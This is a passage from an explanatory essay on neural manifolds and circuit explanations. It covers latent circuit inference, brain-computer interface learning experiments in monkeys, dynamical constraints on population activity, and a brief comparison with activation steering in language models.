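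Low-rank connectivity lets one such pattern drive another. Let *J*ᵢⱼ be the weight of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. The matrix *J* has rank one if

*J*ᵢⱼ = *m*ᵢ*n*ⱼ, or *J* = *mn*ᵀ,

where *m* and *n* are two patterns with one number per neuron. The more the current activity resembles *n*, the more strongly the network drives pattern *m*. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million weights, but two lists of 1,000 numbers determine all of them when the rank is one. A low-rank matrix is a sum of a few such terms. Simple wiring does not have to be low-rank, however. In a ring attractor, each neuron's connections are a copy of its neighbour's, shifted by one place, so a single profile fixes the whole matrix, and yet the rank can be high.

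A latent circuit is a small circuit whose nodes are patterns of this kind. In the simplest, linear case, three equations define it:

*x*′ = *Ax*, *y* = *Qx*, *J* = *QAQ*ᵀ.

Here *x* lists the activity of the latent nodes, *x*′ is its rate of change, and *A* contains the connections between the nodes. The columns of *Q* are the patterns that correspond to the nodes. They have length one and are at right angles to each other, so *Q*ᵀ*y* recovers *x* from the activity *y* of the neurons. Then *y*′ = *QAx* = *QAQ*ᵀ*y* = *Jy*, so the large network with weights *J* reproduces the dynamics of the small circuit.

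Two latent nodes and four neurons are enough for an example. Let node 1 excite node 2 with a weight of 2, and let the activity of each node decay at a rate of 1. The rows of *A* are then (−1, 0) and (2, −1). Let the patterns be

*q*₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and *q*₂ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1).

Multiplying out *QAQ*ᵀ gives *J*, in which each row lists the weights on one neuron's inputs. The first two rows are both (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), and the last two are both (−0.5, −0.5, −1, −1).

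If node 1 starts at 2 and node 2 at 0, each neuron starts at 1 (measured from its baseline rate). The small circuit gives *x*′ = (−2, 4), which corresponds to (1, 1, −3, −3) in the neurons, the same result as multiplying *J* by (1, 1, 1, 1). After one unit of time, the nodes are at about 0.74 and 1.47, and the neurons at about 1.10, 1.10, −0.37 and −0.37. Every neuron contributes to both nodes, so each has mixed selectivity.

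The connection from node 1 to node 2 is spread across all 16 weights in this network. Removing it means subtracting 2*q*₂*q*₁ᵀ from *J*, which changes every weight by 0.5. Someone who examined the neurons one pair at a time would not find any of these changes important.

Such a circuit might be only a convenient redescription. In Engel's example, one neuron drives another. Rotating the axes of their state space by 45 degrees turns the same system into an interaction between the neurons' sum and their difference. In a linear network, any rotation of the latent nodes works equally well if *A* changes to match, so something else must single out one set of nodes. In practice, researchers tie the nodes to the inputs and outputs of a task and use a nonlinear circuit. Manoogian, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying neural population dynamics, manifold geometry, and circuit structure*, present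 this kind of analysis as a way to relate complicated networks to the classical models.

### Many circuits for one manifold

The four-neuron network also shows why a manifold cannot reveal its circuit. Let *B* be a matrix for which *BQ* = 0, and add it to *J*. For any activity on the manifold, *y* = *Qx*, and so

(*J* + *B*)*Qx* = *JQx* + *BQx* = *JQx*.

The extra connections have no effect while the state stays on the manifold, which in this example is the plane spanned by *q*₁ and *q*₂. One suitable *B* has first row (−1, 1, 0, 0), second row (1, −1, 0, 0) and zeros elsewhere. Both patterns give neurons 1 and 2 equal activity, so the inputs these neurons send through *B* cancel.

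Suppose an experimenter pushes the state off the manifold by adding 1 to neuron 1's activity and subtracting 1 from neuron 2's. This displacement stays constant with *J* alone, shrinks with *J* + *B*, and grows with *J* − *B*.

| Weights | Connections between neurons 1 and 2 | Push of (1, −1, 0, 0) after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| *J* | None | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| *J* + *B* | They excite each other | (0.14, −0.14, 0, 0) |
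| *J* − *B* | They inhibit each other | (7.39, −7.39, 0, 0) |

These three circuits would look the same in a recording of undisturbed activity, even though two of them have opposite connections between the same neurons. With a different *B*, the same push could produce activity *on* the manifold. For instance, if *B* = *q*₁(1, −1, 0, 0), the push drives node 1, which then drives node 2.

Such additions are usually only loosely constrained. With *N* neurons and *n* latent nodes, the condition *BQ* = 0 leaves *N*(*N* − *n*) numbers free. That is 8 out of 16 in the example, and 2,100 out of 2,500 in a linear network with 50 neurons and eight nodes.

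Real neurons are not linear, but the problem persists in more realistic models. *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks* (Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner, 2026) explains how circuits with different topologies can produce equivalent low-dimensional dynamics in networks of spiking neurons. An earlier conference abstract with the same title (Pezon, 2024) reports that the theory predicts no one-to-one relation between the way a network's cells differ and the shape of its manifold, and that the two structures can even have different dimensions. Although the symmetry of the connections links them, a network whose cells differ along a ring of preferred directions need not have a ring-shaped manifold.

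The wiring still limits what the population can do and how the properties of single neurons are distributed. Pezon and colleagues use these limits to derive criteria for comparing models with recordings. Considering the neurons' tuning along with the manifold can therefore rule out some circuits that the manifold alone would allow.

Behaviour constrains the possible mechanisms even less than a manifold does. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* compares RNNs that all produce accurate muscle signals for reaching but differ in their internal dynamics and in how much training restructured their recurrent connections. Networks with intermediate restructuring came closest to recordings from monkeys' motor cortex, while those whose recurrent connections stayed nearly random matched poorly.

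### Ignoring colour or motion

A dispute about decision-making in the prefrontal cortex shows what a latent circuit can add to a manifold explanation. It concerns a task in which a monkey sees a patch of moving red and green dots, and a cue tells it whether to judge their colour or their direction of motion. On many trials the two features point to opposite choices, so the monkey has to ignore one of them.

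Most circuit models assume that the context inhibits the irrelevant feature, but regression analyses had found little sign of this. These analyses look for directions in state space along which activity correlates with motion, colour or choice, and along these directions the irrelevant feature appeared almost as strongly as the relevant one. This suggested that large networks, and perhaps the brain, solve the task in a way that no small circuit could.

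Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, tested this by fitting latent circuits to neural activity. Their model is

*y* = *Qx*,

*x*′ = −*x* + *f*(*w*_rec *x* + *w*_in *u*),

*z* = *w*_out *x*,

where *u* is the input from the task, *z* is the choice, and *f* sets negative values to zero. The matrices *w*_rec, *w*_in and *w*_out contain the connections between nodes, from the inputs and to the outputs. The fitting procedure adjusts these matrices and *Q* together to reduce two errors, the mismatch between *Qx* and the recorded activity and the mismatch between the circuit's choices and the correct outputs. The circuit must therefore reproduce the neural activity and also perform the task.

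They first applied the method to RNNs with 50 units, because they could inspect and change every connection. The latent circuit had eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice, and it accounted for 96 percent of the variance in the units' activity. Left motion and green excited the left choice, while right motion and red excited the right choice. The motion-context node inhibited both colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited both motion nodes. Older models that researchers had wired by hand used much the same mechanism.

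Langdon and Engel fitted the latent circuit to the RNN's activity alone, so they could check it against the RNN's actual weights. If the circuit is right, *Q*ᵀ*W*_rec*Q* should equal *w*_rec, where *W*_rec is the RNN's full matrix of recurrent weights and *w*_rec is the circuit's. The two matrices had a correlation of 0.89. The equality holds only approximately, because its derivation assumes a perfect fit and a wider range of states than a simple task produces. The derivation does not require *W*_rec to be low-rank.

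They then weakened connections in both the latent circuit and the RNN. In the latent circuit, weakening the inhibition from the motion context to the colour nodes made choices depend on colour when only motion should matter. The corresponding change in the RNN, spread over its weights in the pattern *qᵢqⱼ*ᵀ, had the same effect. Weakening the connection from red to the right-hand choice made right-hand choices less frequent on colour trials in both models.

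To find out whether other networks solve the task differently, they trained 200 RNNs, fitted 100 latent circuits to each and kept the ten best fits. The best circuits for any one RNN were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.98. Across RNNs, the circuits fell into three clusters. One was symmetric, and the other two favoured the stimuli for one side. Circuits in all three clusters suppressed the irrelevant feature.

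To see why regression had found so little suppression, Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read the strength of motion from an RNN. Motion appeared equally strong in both contexts along the decoder's direction, but in the same RNN it was suppressed along the latent circuit's motion direction when colour mattered. They settled the conflict by stimulating the network. Pushing the activity along the latent circuit's direction shifted the choices on motion trials as if the motion had been stronger, while a push of the same size along the decoder's direction had little effect.

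Both directions can exist in one network. Suppose unit *a* drives the choice and responds to motion only when motion is relevant, while unit *b* always responds to motion but has no influence on the choice. A decoder trained on trials from both contexts will rely on *b*, since *b* predicts motion more consistently. The network will then seem not to suppress irrelevant motion, although it does suppress the only motion signal that affects the choice.

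This result is good evidence against inferring a computation from correlations, but weaker evidence for preferring circuits to manifolds. The decisive experiment pushed activity along a direction in state space, and a Hopfieldian could have done the same without estimating any connections. The latent circuit helped by identifying which direction to try. Its distinctive contribution was to the experiments that changed weights, because a manifold alone is not enough to predict the effects of those changes.

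Langdon and Engel also found that their RNNs used a mechanism that earlier researchers had described purely in terms of dynamics, in which the flow of activity near certain states selects the relevant input. They regard this dynamical account as a local description of the same inhibition. Both accounts applied to the same networks, although they had looked like competing theories of how a network ignores a stimulus.

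### Monkey prefrontal cortex

Langdon and Engel then fitted circuits to the recordings that the regression studies had used, from two monkeys performing the colour-and-motion task. After leaving out neurons with too few trials, they had 483 from one monkey and 323 from the other. In the fitted circuits, each context again inhibited the irrelevant feature, and the neural activity showed suppression along the circuits' motion and colour directions. When they set all connections between latent nodes to zero, the model yielded other directions with less suppression, much as regression had.

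Nobody had stimulated these monkeys' neurons along either set of directions, so the researchers looked at errors instead. If suppression keeps the irrelevant feature from influencing the choice, it should be weaker when the monkey chooses wrongly. On trials where colour and motion pointed to opposite choices, suppression was weaker when the monkey made an error, in both contexts and both monkeys. This is only correlational evidence linking the directions to behaviour.

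The eight directions of the latent circuits also accounted for only 11 percent of the total variance in recorded activity in one monkey and 7 percent in the other. Much of the rest may be unrelated to the task, but the fit cannot show this.

Inputs from other brain areas pose a harder problem. In the interview with Brain Inspired, Engel says that in the extreme case, the recorded neurons might not be connected to each other at all, and complex input from elsewhere might produce all their activity. If a model is based on wrong assumptions about the inputs, the connections inferred from it can be completely wrong. For example, if another area had already suppressed the irrelevant feature, a latent circuit could wrongly place the inhibition in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers can check the weights in an RNN but could not check the connections in the monkeys, so the evidence for this circuit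 is much weaker in the prefrontal cortex than in the RNNs.

### Whether the circuit is needed

According to Langdon and colleagues, Barack and Krakauer suggest that understanding computation through circuits may be unnecessary, or even intractable, where selectivity is mixed. This is a stronger claim than that wiring is a second-level explainer, but there is a serious argument for it. If many circuits produce the same manifold, the manifold captures what they have in common. The details of one animal's wiring would explain how that animal came to have the manifold, but would add little about why animals with such a manifold behave as they do. Those details may also be impossible to recover, because low-dimensional activity leaves most of the weights undetermined.

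Latent circuits partly answer the worry about reach. Researchers need to recover only the combinations of weights that a task engages, and for each RNN these were almost the same across good fits. The worry about need is harder to resolve because the answer depends on what one wants to explain. The three circuits in the table above explain undisturbed activity equally well, but explaining why one of them failed after a small injury would require looking at *B*.

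It is also unclear which view a latent circuit supports. It consists of nodes with weighted connections, like a Sherringtonian algorithm. But its nodes are directions in a neural space, as a Hopfieldian would expect, and the network's individual connections can change without affecting it as long as their overall pattern survives. Engel's interviewer recalls Barack telling Engel, during their public debate, that latent circuits are not real. Engel answers that they predict the effects of changing a network's connections. That is a good reason to take them seriously in RNNs. She adds that her group has not yet tested such predictions in an experiment.

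Langdon and colleagues warn that the brain may not solve a task with low-rank wiring just because engineers can build low-rank networks that solve it. They also don't know whether low-dimensional manifolds always come from low-dimensional connectivity.

Hawes and Nolan (2026) strengthen this warning in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. They trained RNNs to control a simulated agent that moved along a track and had to stop in a reward zone. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to work out the agent's location by adding up its speed. The first two principal components of the network's activity formed a loop that represented the location on the track.

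The loop controlled the agent's behaviour. The agent never stopped when Hawes and Nolan held the two components at values that meant "far from the reward", and it stopped all along the track when they held them at values for the reward zone. This is the kind of evidence Hopfieldians need, because it shows that a position on a manifold can cause behaviour in an artificial network.

Hawes and Nolan then split the recurrent weights into rank-one parts, or modes, and ordered them by strength. The two strongest modes generated most of the activity on the loop. A network rebuilt from the five strongest earned more than 75 percent of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but reaching a success rate above 99 percent required at least 224 modes. At speeds not used in training, the low-rank networks became much less accurate on trials without a cue.

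The weaker modes correct errors. A sudden change of speed caused an error in the location on the loop, which the full network corrected at the next time step. When the researchers cut the network down to two modes just before the correction, the error remained. Removing the input from the weaker modes to either of the two strongest modes reduced rewards on trials without a cue to zero. This resembles the version of *B* that feeds activity from outside the manifold back into it.

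Hawes and Nolan conclude that manifold-level explanations are incomplete. They also found that a group of less than 2 percent of the neurons, chosen for their effect on behaviour, could predictably shift where the agent stopped. A larger group was needed when they chose neurons by their contribution to the principal components. The result comes from artificial networks that track location, where small errors accumulate. In simpler tasks, such as sorting stimuli into categories, low-rank descriptions seem to capture most of the computation. How much of the wiring an explanation must include may therefore depend on whether it has to cover accuracy under unfamiliar conditions or only behaviour learned in training.

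## Whether neural manifolds limit what a brain can learn

A manifold could be only a summary of the activity that an experimenter happened to record, or it could mark a limit on the activity that a brain can produce. If it is only a summary, an animal that would benefit from a pattern off the manifold should be able to learn to produce it, whereas a limit should make such patterns hard or impossible to learn.

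Neuroscientists use brain-computer interfaces, in which an animal moves a cursor by changing its neural activity, to test whether neural manifolds limit learning. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains that the recorded neurons are the only source of the signal, and that an algorithm called the decoder completely defines how their activity moves the cursor. The experimenter therefore knows which patterns of activity would succeed, but nobody knows this for the movement of a real arm.

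### From spikes to a cursor

In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues recorded from two rhesus monkeys with electrode arrays in the primary motor cortex, an area that helps control movement. They counted a spike whenever the voltage on an electrode crossed a threshold, and treated all the spikes on one electrode as one "unit", which could include several neurons. The spike counts from the 85 to 91 units in each 45-millisecond interval gave a point in a state space of about 90 dimensions.

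The next step, factor analysis, reduced the counts to ten numbers called factors. It assumes that

*u* = Λ*z* + *μ* + noise,

where *u* lists the spike counts, *z* lists the factors and *μ* lists the average counts. Each column of Λ gives the amounts by which one factor raises or lowers the activity of every unit. The noise is independent for each unit, so the factors capture only variation that units share, whereas PCA does not separate shared from private variation. All the possible values of Λ*z* form a flat ten-dimensional subspace, which Sadtler and colleagues call the intrinsic manifold. Its ten dimensions are embedding dimensions, so the activity inside it could have fewer intrinsic ones.

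The decoder then converted the factors into the cursor's velocity *v*. The whole calculation comes down to

*v*ₜ = *M*₁*v*ₜ₋₁ + *M*₂*u*ₜ.

The first term carries over part of the previous velocity, which smooths the motion, and the second adds the effect of the new spikes. The researchers fitted a decoder at the start of each day, which let the monkeys move the cursor from the centre of the screen to any of eight targets in about a second. After a few hundred trials, the researchers changed *M*₂ without warning and gave the monkeys another 400 or 600 trials to adapt.

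### Two neurons that always fire equally

An example with two neurons shows why some changes should be easier to learn than others. Let *a* and *b* be the changes in their firing rates from baseline, and suppose the network always makes *a* and *b* equal, so the manifold is the line *a* = *b*. The original decoder sets the cursor's velocity to *v* = *a* + *b*, where positive values move it to the right, so raising both rates by 5 gives a velocity of 10.

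If the experimenter reverses the decoder to *v* = −(*a* + *b*), raising both rates moves the cursor left. The monkey can adapt by lowering both rates when it wants to go right. It already produces this pattern and only has to use it for a different movement. But if the new decoder is *v* = *a* − *b*, every pattern on the line gives zero velocity. To move the cursor, the monkey would need a pattern off the line, such as (5, −5).

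The experiment used less drastic decoders, because a monkey would soon lose interest if the cursor didn't move. Sadtler and colleagues made within-manifold changes by shuffling the ten factors before converting them into cursor velocity, and outside-manifold changes by shuffling the units before the factor analysis.

To see the difference, suppose that units 1 and 2 always share the value *a* and units 3 and 4 always share the value *b*. The decoder moves the cursor right by the average of the first two and up by the average of the last two. Swapping the two factors exchanges right and up, and the monkey can compensate by exchanging *a* and *b*. Swapping units 2 and 3 instead gives the decoder (*a*, *b*, *a*, *b*), so both averages equal (*a* + *b*)/2. The cursor can then move only along one diagonal, and no choice of *a* and *b* reaches a target off that line.

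### Learning within a session

Sadtler and colleagues measured learning on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means a return to the monkey's performance with the original decoder. The monkeys regained good control in 42 sessions with within-manifold changes, but their performance stayed poor in 54 sessions with outside-manifold changes. When the researchers restored the original decoder, the monkeys were briefly worse at using it after within-manifold changes but not after outside-manifold ones, which suggests that they had learned little during the outside-manifold sessions.

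The outside-manifold decoders might have been harder to learn for some other reason, so the researchers checked that both kinds of change disrupted performance equally at first, turned the decoder through similar angles and required similar changes in the tuning of individual units. The first monkey still had a larger space to search for a solution with the outside-manifold decoders, because those changes shuffled about 39 units on average, while the within-manifold changes shuffled ten factors. The researchers made the search spaces equal for the second monkey, and it too learned the within-manifold decoders better.

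This is strong evidence that the manifold predicts which decoders a monkey can learn quickly, but it does not show that the manifold itself prevents the monkey from learning the others. The researchers changed the decoder but not the manifold, so some property of the wiring could cause both the manifold and the monkeys' failure.

Matthew Golub, a co-author of the 2014 paper, and others later examined how activity changes when a monkey does learn. They analysed 48 within-manifold experiments with three monkeys, including the original two, and compared three main hypotheses:

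- Realignment: the population produces new patterns within the manifold that suit the changed decoder as well as possible.
- Rescaling: activity varies more along factors whose influence on the cursor has weakened, and less along factors whose influence has grown.
- Reassociation: the population keeps its old patterns and uses them for different movements.

Realignment and reassociation make different predictions in the two-neuron example. Suppose the monkey has only used patterns between (−5, −5) and (5, 5), and the new decoder is *v* = −(*a* + *b*)/2. Realignment predicts that the monkey will learn to produce (−10, −10), which restores the original speed of 10. Reassociation predicts that it will use (−5, −5), which moves the cursor in the right direction at half that speed.

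The recordings fitted reassociation. After learning, activity patterns stayed close to each monkey's earlier patterns, and the monkeys remained slower than with the original decoder by about as much as reassociation predicted. Realignment predicted better performance than they achieved. Golub and colleagues also considered partial realignment. The monkeys' performance could have been explained if the activity for each movement had shifted just 15 percent of the way toward the best solution, but that activity changed much more. A weak trend across experiments is consistent with realignment playing a minor part.

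The calculations for realignment were limited to activity patterns that lay within the manifold and kept each unit within its normal firing range. The monkeys still failed to use some of these patterns, so over an hour or two the population seems to be more constrained than a flat ten-dimensional subspace would suggest.

Some differences between sessions may have causes other than such constraints. Hennig, Oby and colleagues (2021), in *Learning is shaped by abrupt changes in neural engagement*, found large, sudden changes in motor cortex activity that resemble changes in arousal and also affect learning with an interface.

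### Practice over several days

Emily Oby and colleagues gave monkeys several days to practise with outside-manifold decoders that monkeys could not learn in one session. The monkeys learned to use them, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Brain changes when mastering new skills* reports that new patterns of neural activity emerged as they learned. In the two-neuron example, the monkey would eventually produce (5, −5). Because the cursor responds only to the recorded units, the researchers could show that the new patterns caused the new skill.

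There is therefore clearer evidence that the manifold limits how quickly a monkey can learn than that it limits what the monkey can ever learn. Sadtler and colleagues had anticipated this, suggesting that within-manifold learning uses the fast mechanisms people use to adapt a familiar movement, while outside-manifold learning resembles learning a new skill and might require the manifold to expand or turn.

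Even quick learning can leave a lasting change. In *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex* (Losey, Hennig and colleagues, 2024), monkeys used a familiar decoder, learned a new one and then returned to the familiar one. Afterwards, their neural activity during the familiar task remained suitable for the new decoder too, and they were no worse at the familiar task.

This is possible because many patterns can produce the same movement. Suppose two neurons have activities *a* and *b* that can vary independently. The familiar decoder computes *a* + *b*, and the new one computes 2*a* − *b*. The familiar decoder gives 10 for both (5, 5) and (7, 3), but the new one gives 5 for the first pattern and 11 for the second. A monkey that has practised with the new decoder could keep using (7, 3) for the familiar task and perform it equally well. The patterns an experimenter records for a task therefore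 depend partly on what else the animal has learned.

### Running the activity backwards

A manifold describes which states a population visits but not the order in which it can visit them. Oby and colleagues (2025) tested this order in monkeys that moved a cursor back and forth between two targets. The population's state took different paths in the two directions. The researchers then linked the cursor to a view of state space in which the paths were distinct and challenged the monkeys to follow one path in reverse.

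Carnegie Mellon University reports that the monkeys could not reverse the path of their neural activity, even with visual feedback and the prospect of a reward. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural population activity is a one way highway* presents this as evidence that population activity has to follow particular sequences. A lack of suitable patterns cannot explain the failure, because the population had already passed through every state on the path in the forward direction.

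Dynamics offer an explanation. In a closed dynamical system, as Chung and Abbott point out, the current state fixes the rate of change, so a state cannot have two different rates of change. If the network's own connections move the state *x* at the rate *f*(*x*), running backwards requires the rate −*f*(*x*). An outside input would have to supply the difference:

*f*(*x*) + input = −*f*(*x*), so input = −2*f*(*x*).

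Suppose that at some state the network is raising one neuron's firing rate by 10 pulses per second every second. Reversing the path at the same speed would require an input that pushes the rate down by 20 pulses per second every second, while also giving every other neuron the right push.

Motor cortex receives input from other areas, so it is not a closed system, but it may come fairly close to one. Chung and Abbott describe an index of how often different changes follow similar states. In monkeys performing a cycling movement, the index was much lower in primary motor cortex than in the muscles or primary sensory cortex.

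In *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) cautiously concludes that these dynamics cannot change *rapidly*. That caution is right for now, because patterns outside the manifold also looked unattainable after a single session, but monkeys learned to produce them with days of practice.

### Where the limit comes from

Sadtler and colleagues presume that the manifold reflects the wiring, but they could not inspect the monkeys' connections, so theorists have tried to reproduce the experiment in artificial networks. *Learning constrains further learning, neuroscientists find* (2019) describes research by Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar, who used networks of spiking neurons. They showed mathematically that existing patterns are easy to rearrange within the manifold, while patterns outside it require larger changes to the synapses. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a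 goal driven learning behaviour* attributes the difference to the quality of the feedback. In its model, the network must learn the error signal that guides changes in its recurrent connections, and it learns a useful signal more easily for within-manifold changes. The manifold can also stay the same while the connections change.

*Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning* attributes the learning mainly to changes outside motor cortex. It describes RNNs that control a cursor and receive feedback about its position. In one set of simulations, the recurrent weights stayed fixed and only the input weights could change. After 200 trials, the networks had typically recovered 90 percent of their lost performance with within-manifold decoders and 40 percent with outside-manifold ones. When the recurrent weights could change instead, the networks learned both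 kinds of decoder almost perfectly. Monkeys learn within-manifold decoders better, so changes in the input fit their short-term learning better than changes in the recurrent wiring.

The study also tried to explain why some within-manifold decoders are harder to learn than others, a question the 2014 experiments left open. It measured controllability, or how easily an input can push the network's state in a given direction. A statistical model that combined controllability with the required change in feedback-driven dynamics accounted for about 52 percent of the variation in learning speed. Models based on geometric measures, such as the angle between the old and new decoders, accounted for 19 to 26 percent.

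One comparison used networks that received feedback through either four or twelve independent channels. Activity during the original task was similarly low-dimensional in both, but the networks with twelve channels learned both within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders well, while those with four had trouble with the outside-manifold ones. Networks whose manifolds have similar dimensionality can therefore differ in what they can learn.

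The two neurons show how this can happen. Suppose that they receive two inputs, *s* and *t*, with

*a* = *s* + *t* and *b* = *s* − *t*.

If the original task never uses *t*, then *t* = 0 and the neurons always fire equally, so an experimenter would record the line *a* = *b*. The monkey could still learn the decoder *a* − *b*, which gives 2*t*, just by starting to use the second input, though the experimenter might predict that it couldn't. In a brain without that input, the experimenter would record the same line, but the decoder would be unlearnable until the wiring changed.

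*Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning* predicts that fast learning in the brain depends on changes upstream of the motor cortex. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* is consistent with this. It reports that when two monkeys adapted to a changed decoder in three-dimensional virtual reality, the adaptation already appeared in activity before the movement. This does not show where the brain changed, since an area can pass on a signal that another area has adapted.

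*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes another model, in which outside-manifold changes to a trained decoder caused large errors, while within-manifold changes did not disrupt performance. Sadtler and colleagues chose changes that were equally disruptive at first and then compared how well the monkeys recovered. The model's result therefore concerns the immediate damage more than the ability to learn, so it is not a simple confirmation of the monkey experiments.

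### What each view can take from the experiments

The learning experiments give Hopfieldians better evidence than a plot of population activity does. A property of the whole population predicted which decoders the monkeys could learn, even though the researchers had matched the changes the decoders required of individual units. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that the population's shared patterns may be closer to the basic units of voluntary control than single neurons are. The experiment with reversed paths shows that how the state moves through the space also matters, as Hopfieldians would expect.

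Sherringtonians can answer that all the leading explanations of the limit involve connections. Hopfieldians can accept this and still place the connections at the second level, arguing that the monkey fails because the population cannot reach the required state.

The networks with four and twelve channels make that answer harder to defend. One test of a first-level explainer is whether anything else still matters once it is held fixed. The manifolds of these networks were about the same, but the number of input channels still affected learning, so the manifold alone is not enough for a first-level explanation of what a network can learn. A Hopfieldian could add controllability to the explanation, since it also describes movement through state space. But controllability includes the effects of inputs that the network may not be using, which cannot be seen in recordings of ordinary activity.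 The researchers needed the model's connections to calculate it.

These results also may not extend from moving a cursor to thinking. All the experiments recorded from motor areas or simulated them, and Barack and Krakauer's strict definition of representation excludes many motor signals. Sadtler and colleagues speculate that creative thinking might also involve patterns inside and outside existing manifolds, but nobody has tested this with an interface.

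### Doubts about low dimensionality

Monkeys in these experiments perform simple, repetitive movements, which could make their neural activity look simpler than it is. For example, averaging the activity for each of eight targets gives eight points, which span at most seven dimensions no matter how many neurons are recorded. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* gives simple movements as one possible reason that recordings are low-dimensional, and structured connectivity as the other.

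Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli made the worry precise by showing that, if activity changes smoothly, the task sets an approximate upper limit on its dimensionality. The limit is calculated by dividing each task variable's range by the distance over which activity changes appreciably, then multiplying the results. If a monkey reaches in directions spanning 360 degrees for 600 milliseconds, and activity changes appreciably over 90 degrees or 150 milliseconds, the limit is roughly 4 × 4 = 16 dimensions, whether the experimenter records a hundred neurons or a million. A measured dimensionality near 16 would be little evidence about the circuit, while one far below 16 would suggest a further constraint.

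The learning experiments give some evidence that simple tasks are not the only reason for the manifold. If they were, the monkeys should quickly produce other patterns when a new task rewards them. The outside-manifold decoders rewarded such patterns, but the monkeys could not adapt to these decoders within a session.

Another problem is that the variance in very large recordings can decline across components without a natural cut-off. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed mice 2,800 natural images and recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex. The variance along each principal component fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the component's rank. At that rate, if there were 1,000 components, the first ten would hold 39 percent of the variance and the first hundred 69 percent.

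Jason Manley and colleagues (2024) recorded up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. Half the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animals' behaviour, but the number of reliable dimensions kept rising as the researchers included more neurons. A recording of 90 units could not have revealed most of these dimensions.

These results are strong evidence against treating ten as the number of dimensions of a brain area. Sadtler and colleagues don't claim that it is. Their daily estimates ranged from 4 to 16, averaging just below ten, and they expect the true number to depend on the animal's behaviour and perhaps its skill. The result about learning requires only that some directions in state space are much harder to reach than others, which could be true in a space of ten dimensions or ten thousand. Activity with many embedding dimensions can also have few intrinsic ones, as with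 the twisted ring of head-direction cells, but that possibility does not show that the activity in the large recordings has few intrinsic dimensions.

Mark Humphries (2021) distinguishes two readings of the methods that find low-dimensional structure. On the weak reading, they are a convenient way to make sense of complicated data. On the strong reading, they reveal the signals with which a circuit computes. The interface experiments support more than the weak reading, because structure found in one set of trials predicted what monkeys could learn in the next. But the experiments do not establish the strong reading. The decoder used the ten factors because Sadtler and colleagues built it that way, which is not evidence that neurons elsewhere in the brain use them.

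### Interventions on and off the manifold in language models

Researchers who change a language model's activations can similarly move them to values that the model normally produces or to values that it rarely or never produces. A straight step can easily leave a curved manifold, as the ring of three head-direction neurons shows. The state is (20, 5, 5) when the head points to 0 degrees and (0, 15, 15) when it points to 180 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them is (10, 10, 10), which lies at the centre of the ring and corresponds to no direction. An intervention that follows the manifold would instead move the state around the ring.

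When Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of the character count, the activations stayed close to the manifold because the inserted averages lie on the model's curve. Adding a fixed vector to the activations could move them off the manifold.

In 2025, Satchel Grant and colleagues showed that common interventions in interpretability research often push activations away from the values a network normally produces. Some of these departures are harmless because they lie in directions that do not affect the behaviour under study. Others activate pathways that are normally dormant, and a researcher may mistake the resulting behaviour for the network's usual way of working. The same risk applies to the four-neuron networks with identical manifolds but different wiring. Grant and colleagues also adapted a training method to keep altered activations closer to their natural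 range.

Yao Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a restricted form of steering to reduce needless reasoning in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Strengthening an ordinary steering vector worked up to a point, then stopped helping or did harm. The researchers attributed this to parts of the vector outside the low-dimensional subspace in which the activations mostly vary, and removed those parts by projection. If the subspace were the line *a* = *b*, for example, projection would turn the steering vector (3, 1) into (2, 2) by discarding (1, −1). With this change, steering shortened the output by up to 71 percent and maintained accuracy on several mathematical tests.

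The parallel with the monkeys is only suggestive. A researcher can write any activation vector directly into a language model, but a monkey has to produce the pattern with its own neurons. The language model experiments test how later layers respond to an unusual state, whereas the monkey experiments test whether a network can reach one. Projection may also help simply by removing noise from steering vectors, which researchers estimate from limited data. Discarding most of a vector's dimensions removes noise whether or not the remaining subspace reflects a limit on the model.

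A closer counterpart would involve learning. Researchers could freeze a language model's weights, change how its activations produce an output, and train only a set of input vectors placed before the prompt. Some of the new output rules would depend on directions in which the activations normally vary, and others on directions in which they hardly vary. If training succeeded only with the first kind of rule, even when both kinds were equally difficult at the start, the model would have a limit much like the monkeys'.

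## Dynamical and mechanistic explanation

Monkeys could not run their neural activity backwards, probably because the motor cortex moves its own state forward along the path. This explanation uses a rule for how the state changes, without referring to any particular neuron or connection. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether such a rule can explain anything by itself. If such a rule only restates the behaviour in mathematical form, many Hopfieldian explanations are descriptions that still need to be explained by a circuit.

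A mechanistic explanation shows how a phenomenon arises from a system's parts, their activities and their organization. *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (Zednik, 2011) describes how researchers usually find one. They divide the system into parts, divide the behaviour into simpler operations, and try to show which part performs which operation. In the account of the fly's compass, for example, E-PG neurons hold the heading and P-EN neurons shift it.

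A dynamical explanation starts from state variables, which are numbers that together describe the system at one moment, and gives equations for how they change. One can use the equations to find the attractors, the starting states that lead to each, and the bifurcations, which are points where a gradual change in conditions makes an attractor appear or vanish.

Sherringtonian explanations are mechanistic, and many Hopfieldian ones are dynamical. But Hopfieldian explanations can also be mechanistic, because a mechanism can have whole populations of neurons as its parts.

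### The steam governor

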